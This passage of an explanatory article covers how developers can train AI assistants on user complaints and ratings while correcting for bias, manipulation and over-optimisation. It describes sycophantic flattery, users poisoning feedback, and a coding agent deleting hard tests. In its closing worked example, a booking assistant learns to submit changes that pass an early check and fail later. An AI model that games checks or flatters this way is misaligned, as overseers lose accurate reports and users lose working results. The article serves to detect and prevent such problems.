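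These ratings apply to whole conversations, and only some users give them. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't observe how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The most common kind of severe case in ordinary use, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, had the same bias as the users' raw ratings. They wrote 360 prompts that invited problematic answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more answers barely changed how often the selected answer was problematic. This reward model didn't reproduce the bias, but a developer couldn't rely on it to correct the bias either.

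Users react differently to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what people wrote about ChatGPT online. In about 9% of the discussions, users expressed serious concern, such as that constant approval made the assistant's feedback meaningless. Others liked the validation, and some described it as a source of emotional support. A developer who looks only at average ratings would miss this disagreement.

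### Users who try to influence the model

Some users give insincere complaints or praise to change what a model does, though not all of them mean harm. A user may flag accurate criticism of a politician they support, or press thumbs-down on a correct refusal, hoping the model will eventually comply. In the chatbot-comparison logs that Liu and colleagues studied, people praised answers to coax the model into giving more harmful ones.

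Users can also attack a model deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that ordinary users, who can only react to a model's answers, can make it repeat false information to everyone by giving a small amount of malicious feedback. It also cites evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the training data. If so, collecting more honest feedback would protect a model less than one might expect.

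Complaint logs are easy to distort because honest complaints are rare. In the earlier example of a group that seldom complains, 1,000 responses drew about 2 complaints, and counting each one 100 times gave an estimate of 200 dissatisfied users. Ten insincere complaints would raise the estimate to 1,200, more than the number of responses. Clipping the weights at 50 would lower it to 600, but with the same clipping, the honest complaints alone would give 100. Satisfied users can't offset the insincere complaints because their satisfaction appears in the log only as silence.

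Complaints that make one answer less likely also make other answers more likely. A group that wants the model to recommend a particular product could therefore benefit from complaining when it recommends other products. Each complaint might look reasonable to a reviewer who sees it alone.

Williams and colleagues also suggest that a user could train a personalised model, deliberately or by accident, to behave harmfully only with people who share that user's profile. General tests would probably not reveal this, just as they did not reveal the behaviour aimed at 2% of users.

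A sudden burst of similar complaints may be manipulation, or many people may have run into the same new fault on the same day. If developers discard the burst, they may lose the most useful reports in the log, but if they train on it, they may give a few organised users control over everyone's answers.

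## How can developers test and repair such a reward?

Developers need evidence beyond complaints to find problems users didn't report, estimate how readily users complain, and check whether the policy has learned to exploit the reward model's score. They can review cases where users stayed silent or examine records of what happened afterwards, but each kind of evidence leaves some questions unanswered.

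### Silence that nobody has checked

The simplest remedy is to draw a random sample of responses without complaints and have people review them. Suppose that reviewers judge 120 of 1,000 silent cases to be bad. The estimate is 12%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) = 0.020,

or about two percentage points either way. The margin is about the same for a log of 100,000 responses as for one of 100 million.

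Developers can also use the audit to estimate the share of bad responses that draw complaints. If 2% of 100,000 responses drew a complaint, and all the complaints were justified, the 98,000 that drew none contain about 11,760 more bad responses. Users therefore complained about 2,000 of 13,760 bad responses, or 14.5%. Allowing for the margin of error, the share is between about 13% and 17%. Reviewers also count errors that users overlooked, so this figure is the chance that a user both notices a fault and reports it.

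Such audits are likely to find many failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 WildChat interactions and found that 79% of the failures were invisible, meaning that users gave no overt sign of a problem. When Potts and Sudhof replaced the old answers with ones from three newer models, failures became much rarer, but most were still invisible. Real users never saw the replacement answers, so this last finding is only an estimate of how they would have reacted.

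Reviewers could use the several kinds of invisible failure defined in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) as a checklist. In one, the assistant sounds authoritative and the user leaves satisfied with wrong information. In another, the assistant competently answers a question the user didn't ask. Reviewers shouldn't fail a conversation merely because it contains friction. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) found friction in roughly half of the 249,834 conversations it analyzed and describes it as often productive.

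A larger sample doesn't correct the reviewers' own mistakes. If they catch 80% of bad responses and wrongly fail 5% of good ones, and they fail 12% of responses overall, the true rate of bad responses is 9.3%. Using several reviewers per case helps. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on labels from single annotators, training seemed to make almost no difference to one type of model, whose accuracy stayed near 59%. On cases where three annotators agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. But users may also disagree about the cases that divide reviewers, and a test restricted to unanimous cases leaves those out.

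The audit can also miss rare faults. If one silent response in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including no such errors. Developers can sample more heavily from medical or legal conversations, then reduce the weight of those cases when they estimate the overall error rate.

### Complaint propensities that nobody knows

Random variation in how developers ask users for feedback can separate users' propensity to respond from the quality of the answer, because the request affects who responds but does not change the answer. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. The review *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) cites a framework that uses instruments to remove confounding from preference data.

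Suppose a developer asks 10,000 random users whether the answer met their needs, 30% reply, and 10% of those say no. If everyone who didn't reply was satisfied, 3% of the users asked were dissatisfied. If no one who didn't reply was satisfied, 73% were. Random selection makes the users asked resemble those not asked, but the users who reply may still differ from those who don't.

The developer can learn more by varying the effort at random. Suppose a small payment raises the reply rate from 30% to 50%, and 14% of those who reply say no. The share of all users who report dissatisfaction rises from 3% to 7%. If the payment brought in extra people without changing anyone's answer or putting anyone off, one in five of the extra respondents was dissatisfied (4 of 20 percentage points), twice the rate among those who would have replied without it. The half who still didn't reply could be happier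 or unhappier than either group, so the developer can be certain only that between 7% and 57% of users were dissatisfied.

Customer service research suggests that customers who don't reply are often less satisfied. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used a model to predict satisfaction from transcripts. The average was 3.62 for 537 sessions with a survey response and 2.91 for 8,343 without one. An earlier study of a chat service, *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018), also concluded that customers who left no rating had probably had worse experiences. Both studies inferred the missing ratings with models that researchers could check only against ratings from customers who had replied.

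Comparing two versions of a product doesn't remove this problem. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that even in a fully randomised test, the version a user receives can affect whether they answer the survey. Suppose 20% of users are dissatisfied with each version, and 30% of the old version's users reply, whether satisfied or not. The new version is more flattering, and only 15% of its dissatisfied users reply, while its satisfied users still reply at 30%. Reported dissatisfaction falls from 20% to 11%, although actual dissatisfaction hasn't changed.

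Developers can model who replies and weight the replies accordingly. *USM* (2024) did this for surveys in a recommendation feed. In live tests, the share of survey responses reporting inappropriate content fell by 3.53%, and the share reporting sexual content fell by 1.44%. As with complaint weights, unrecorded differences would still bias the result, for example if a bad mood makes people skip the survey.

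Asking too often creates another bias. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) cites average response rates of 4.4% for mail surveys and 0.75% for online surveys, and recommends keeping the number of requests per user constant as a company adds surveys. *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (2023), a study of remote meetings, found that response rates fell and ratings rose the longer the survey ran. Leaving out answers given in under four seconds cut the share of people who gave top marks to both questions by 14 percentage points.

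Varying the request also can't separate answer features that always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of professional topics that always receive a formal tone. A developer would have to vary the tone within a topic to learn whether users dislike the formality or the topic's usual answers.

### Errors that users cannot see

For some tasks, developers can check the result without asking anyone, by running tests on code, looking up a booking in the reservation system, or seeing whether a customer later reversed a transaction. Suppose an assistant reports 2,000 successful booking changes, but the reservation system shows that 100 of them failed. If 12 of the 100 affected users and 19 of the other 1,900 complained, the chance of a complaint is 12% after a failure and 1% after a success. The developer can use these two rates to correct the log for this task.

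The assistant must have no influence over the check. A coding agent that can edit the tests may pass them by deleting the difficult ones. Even tests that the agent can't edit cover only what their writers thought of, and training on them encourages code that passes without doing what the user needed.

Later reversals catch faults that no test anticipated, but they have many other causes. A customer may cancel a correct booking because a meeting moved, and a programmer may delete good code because the project changed. The assistant may also not be at fault for a bad result. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, the model scored 4.8% of sessions as good for the agent's handling but low for satisfaction with the product itself. A session in which an airline's assistant correctly explains a harsh refund policy would fall into this group.

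Many requests, such as those for advice about a friendship, leave no record that a developer can use to check whether the answer was sound. A developer who relies on outcome checks will therefore know most about coding and transactions. If those checks dominate the reward, training may improve the tasks they measure and leave the others dependent on users' ratings.

### Ratings that come too early

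An experiment at Microsoft Research shows how a rating can count against help that worked. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people in the United States write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid work at a client company.

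For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen participants used an interface that made them plan. After their first request, it asked what message they wanted to convey, who would read it and what the reader should take from it. It then offered choices of analysis and structure before writing a draft. The other 144 had an ordinary chat window beside their document. Everyone used the ordinary chat window for the second brief. The table shows how the planning group differed from the others.

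| Measure | First brief | Second brief |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, AI judge (scale 1 to 4) | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Quality, human raters, 107 of the briefs (1 to 4) | +0.44 | +0.43 |
| Helpfulness of the AI (1 to 5) | −0.34 | Not asked |
| Sense of control (1 to 5) | −0.25 | Not asked |
| Workload (1 to 10) | +0.75 | +0.15, not significant |
| Recalled the topic three days later | 65% against 46% | 54% against 38% |

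The planning interface improved the briefs, but people who used it rated the AI as less helpful. A reward model trained on those ratings would have learned to favor skipping the planning. The benefit carried over to the second brief, when these participants gave the AI clearer goals and divided the task into more explicit steps without being prompted.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. It was 0.29 standard deviations for the first brief and 0.21 for the second, based on scores from an AI judge, GPT-5.4, that agreed only moderately with the human raters. The judge read the briefs without formatting because headings had affected its scores, while the human raters saw the formatting. Only 159 people returned for the memory test.

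Users also had some reason to give low ratings. People in the planning group spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others. Someone who needs an adequate brief quickly could reasonably prefer the ordinary assistant. A developer has to decide how much extra time a better brief is worth to users, and neither the quality score nor the rating determines this.

Asking users later would help when they eventually discover the result, as with a booking. It may not help here, because a writer rarely sees the brief they would have written with another interface. A developer could ask a random half of users immediately and the other half a week later to see how much opinions change, but many people won't respond to the later request. Measuring the finished work doesn't require a reply, but it won't always distinguish two assistants, as the email study by Naveed and Fain showed.

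### Many weak signals and one trusted signal

Developers also have to decide how to interpret a user copying an answer, regenerating it or leaving. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, interpreted similar behavior for Twitter notifications by starting from a rare signal with a clear meaning, a click on "See less often". They assumed that nobody who clicked it valued the notification, and used these clicks as an anchor to interpret users' other behavior.

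This works like dividing complaints by a propensity. Suppose that users who don't value a notification click "See less often" 2% of the time, and users who do value it never click it. If the click rate is 0.2% among notifications that drew a reply, then 0.2% / 2%, or 10%, of those notifications were unwanted. So if a user replies, there is a 90% chance that they valued the notification.

The method rests on three assumptions. First, the probability that a user uses the anchor must depend on whether they valued the item, whatever else they did. Second, the anchor must not cause the other behaviour. Third, once a user has used the anchor, the actions that led up to it must add no information about whether they valued the item.

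The developer must also identify what else makes people use the anchor. Milli and colleagues initially left out that users often open a notification before deciding they want fewer like it. Opening it therefore raised the chance of a "See less often" click for reasons other than low value, and the model wrongly treated most signs of interest as signs of dislike. The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification given each action, starting from an assumed 50%.

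| Action | Without the link from opening to the anchor | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched the video | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

The second column looks more sensible, but it doesn't prove that the model measures what users value. Milli and colleagues checked whether the results fitted their expectations but didn't compare them with a survey. They also estimated part of the model by assuming that notifications sent at random had no value to anyone, which they describe as a rough heuristic.

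A chat developer could use confirmed error reports as the anchor and estimate from them what a regeneration or an early departure means. The estimates would be wrong if something else, such as users' expertise, affected both whether they regenerate a response and how willing they are to report errors. And if a new policy makes people less willing to report errors, every signal tied to the anchor will look better than it should.

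### Too much optimisation

Developers have four main ways to keep training from pushing the policy into answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

The first is to give user signals a small weight. If the weight is w, the total reward is

(1 − w) × main reward + w × user score.

If a flattering answer loses 1 point of main reward and gains 3 points of user score, it raises the total reward only when w, the weight on the user score, is above 0.25. But an answer that gains 10 points for the same loss raises the total once w passes 0.09, and training selects for such answers. A small weight makes the exploit harder to find but doesn't rule it out. Adding any signal also reduces the relative influence of the others, which OpenAI suspects happened in its 2025 update.

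Using the signal only to select training examples puts a firmer limit on how much it can change the policy. If the developer samples eight answers, keeps the best and trains the policy to imitate it, no answer can become more than eight times as likely in that round, provided the policy learns exactly what it is shown. After three rounds the limit is 512 times, so it offers little protection when selection is repeated. Meta, which used its user signals this way, also compares accepted and rejected answers for features such as length, emojis and stock phrases. A large difference suggests that the selection is rewarding style.

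Reward models also go out of date quickly, and retraining them on fresh data addresses this. Nie and colleagues trained one on data up to September 2024. It agreed with annotators on 61% of comparisons from live chats collected in that period, but on only 50% to 51% in the next three batches, which is no better than chance. A model trained on data that included the December batch reached 67% on that batch. These results used annotators' labels rather than complaints. Fresh complaints would likewise teach a model about current answers, but they would still omit faults that nobody reports.

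The easiest limit to add is to stop when the reward model prefers the new policy too often. Other developers would have to find their own threshold rather than copy Meta's 65%. A policy can also do harm well below the threshold if the reward model is wrong about a common type of answer.

Selection with few rounds, plus a win-rate limit as an alarm, seems the safest way to use complaints while their meaning is uncertain. Neither measures whether the policy has improved, so developers still need the audits and outcome checks.

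### Propensities that change with the policy

According to Jagerman and colleagues, the usual way to measure propensities in search is to run a randomised experiment before training. The developer of a chat policy has to repeat the measurement after training, because the new policy makes a different mix of errors.

In the earlier example, where complaints halved while serious errors doubled, an audit of silent cases would have exposed the problem. About 26% of the old policy's silent responses contained a serious error, compared with 59% of the new one's. The developer can add the serious errors in silent cases to those that drew complaints, then use the total to calculate the new propensity.

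Smaller changes are harder to detect. With 1,000 silent cases from each policy and about 12% of them bad, the margin of error on the difference is nearly three percentage points. A company that releases several versions a day, as Cursor does, can't audit each one on this scale. It could audit continuously and compare each week with the one before, but it would find some problems only after release.

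Developers also need new estimates when the interface changes. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users judged answers more harshly when the whole text appeared at once than when the same text appeared gradually. Longer waits had no detectable effect on votes for answers that users watched being written, but they made people less likely to keep asking questions.

### Consent and privacy

Audits require someone to read conversations that users may have thought were private. If reviewers read only the conversations of users who agreed to it, the sample is no longer random. Suppose 40% of users agree and 12% of their silent cases are bad. The rate among all users could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the unread silent cases are bad, to about 65%, if all of them are.

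Removing personal details protects users but can hide the assistant's errors. Meta filters out high-risk identifiers before annotators see a conversation. A reviewer can't tell whether an assistant booked the wrong date if the filter has deleted the dates.

Automated analysis that reports only totals can cover more conversations. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* used a privacy-preserving method on its quarter of a million conversations and found that high-stakes tasks were concentrated in advisory and professional work. People may be least willing to share these conversations. A developer can measure the analysis's errors on volunteers' conversations, but has to assume that the errors are similar on everyone else's.

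Outcome checks may link a conversation to a later purchase or medical record. A user who agrees to a review of the chat hasn't necessarily agreed to that link, so the developer should ask about it separately and delete the linked data once the audit is finished.

### A protocol for one product

Suppose a travel agency's assistant changes flight bookings in 100,000 conversations a week, and the agency wants to train it partly on complaints. The agency could proceed as follows.

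1. **Log the circumstances.** For each conversation, record the model version, the interface, any complaint and whether the agency asked for a rating. With the user's consent, also record what the reservation system shows 48 hours later.
2. **Measure the current version.** Have three reviewers judge 1,000 random silent conversations without knowing which version wrote them, and check a sample of complaints for false ones.
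3. **Ask for ratings at random.** Ask 2% of users, each at most once a month, half of them straight away and half after the trip.
4. **Train cautiously.** Estimate propensities separately for each type of fault and weight complaints accordingly. Use the complaint score only to choose among eight candidate answers, and take the main reward from the reservation system.
5. **Fix the release rule.** Block the release if failed bookings or bad silent cases rise by more than the margin of error, whatever happens to complaints. Set the sample sizes in advance, because almost anything would pass a tiny trial.
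6. **Run a trial.** Give the new version to a random 10% of users for a week, then repeat the audit for both versions.

The rule should also let reviewers block a release on their own judgement. OpenAI committed to this after its 2025 update, even when user tests look good. Suppose the trial produces these results and all the complaints are justified.

| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
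| Conversations with a complaint | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Users asked for a rating who replied | 30% | 26% |
| Respondents who were dissatisfied | 14% | 11% |
| Reward model prefers the new version | – | 62% |
| Silent conversations judged bad | 12% | 16% |
| Bookings that failed, out of 10,000 | 4.0% | 5.5% |

In the first four rows, the new version does better or shows no cause for alarm. But the rule blocks the release because the share of bad silent cases rose by four points, above the margin of three, and failed bookings rose by 1.5 points, above the margin of 0.6. Across complaints and silent cases together, bad conversations rose from 14.6% to 17.7%, while the share of them that drew a complaint fell from 20% to 11%.

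The agency then looks at the extra failures. Most are changes that the airline accepted at first and rejected a few hours later. To compute the reward, the agency had checked the reservation system as soon as each conversation ended, so the assistant had learned to submit requests that went through at first and failed later. The agency moves this check to 48 hours after the conversation, retrains the assistant and starts a new trial with new propensity estimates.
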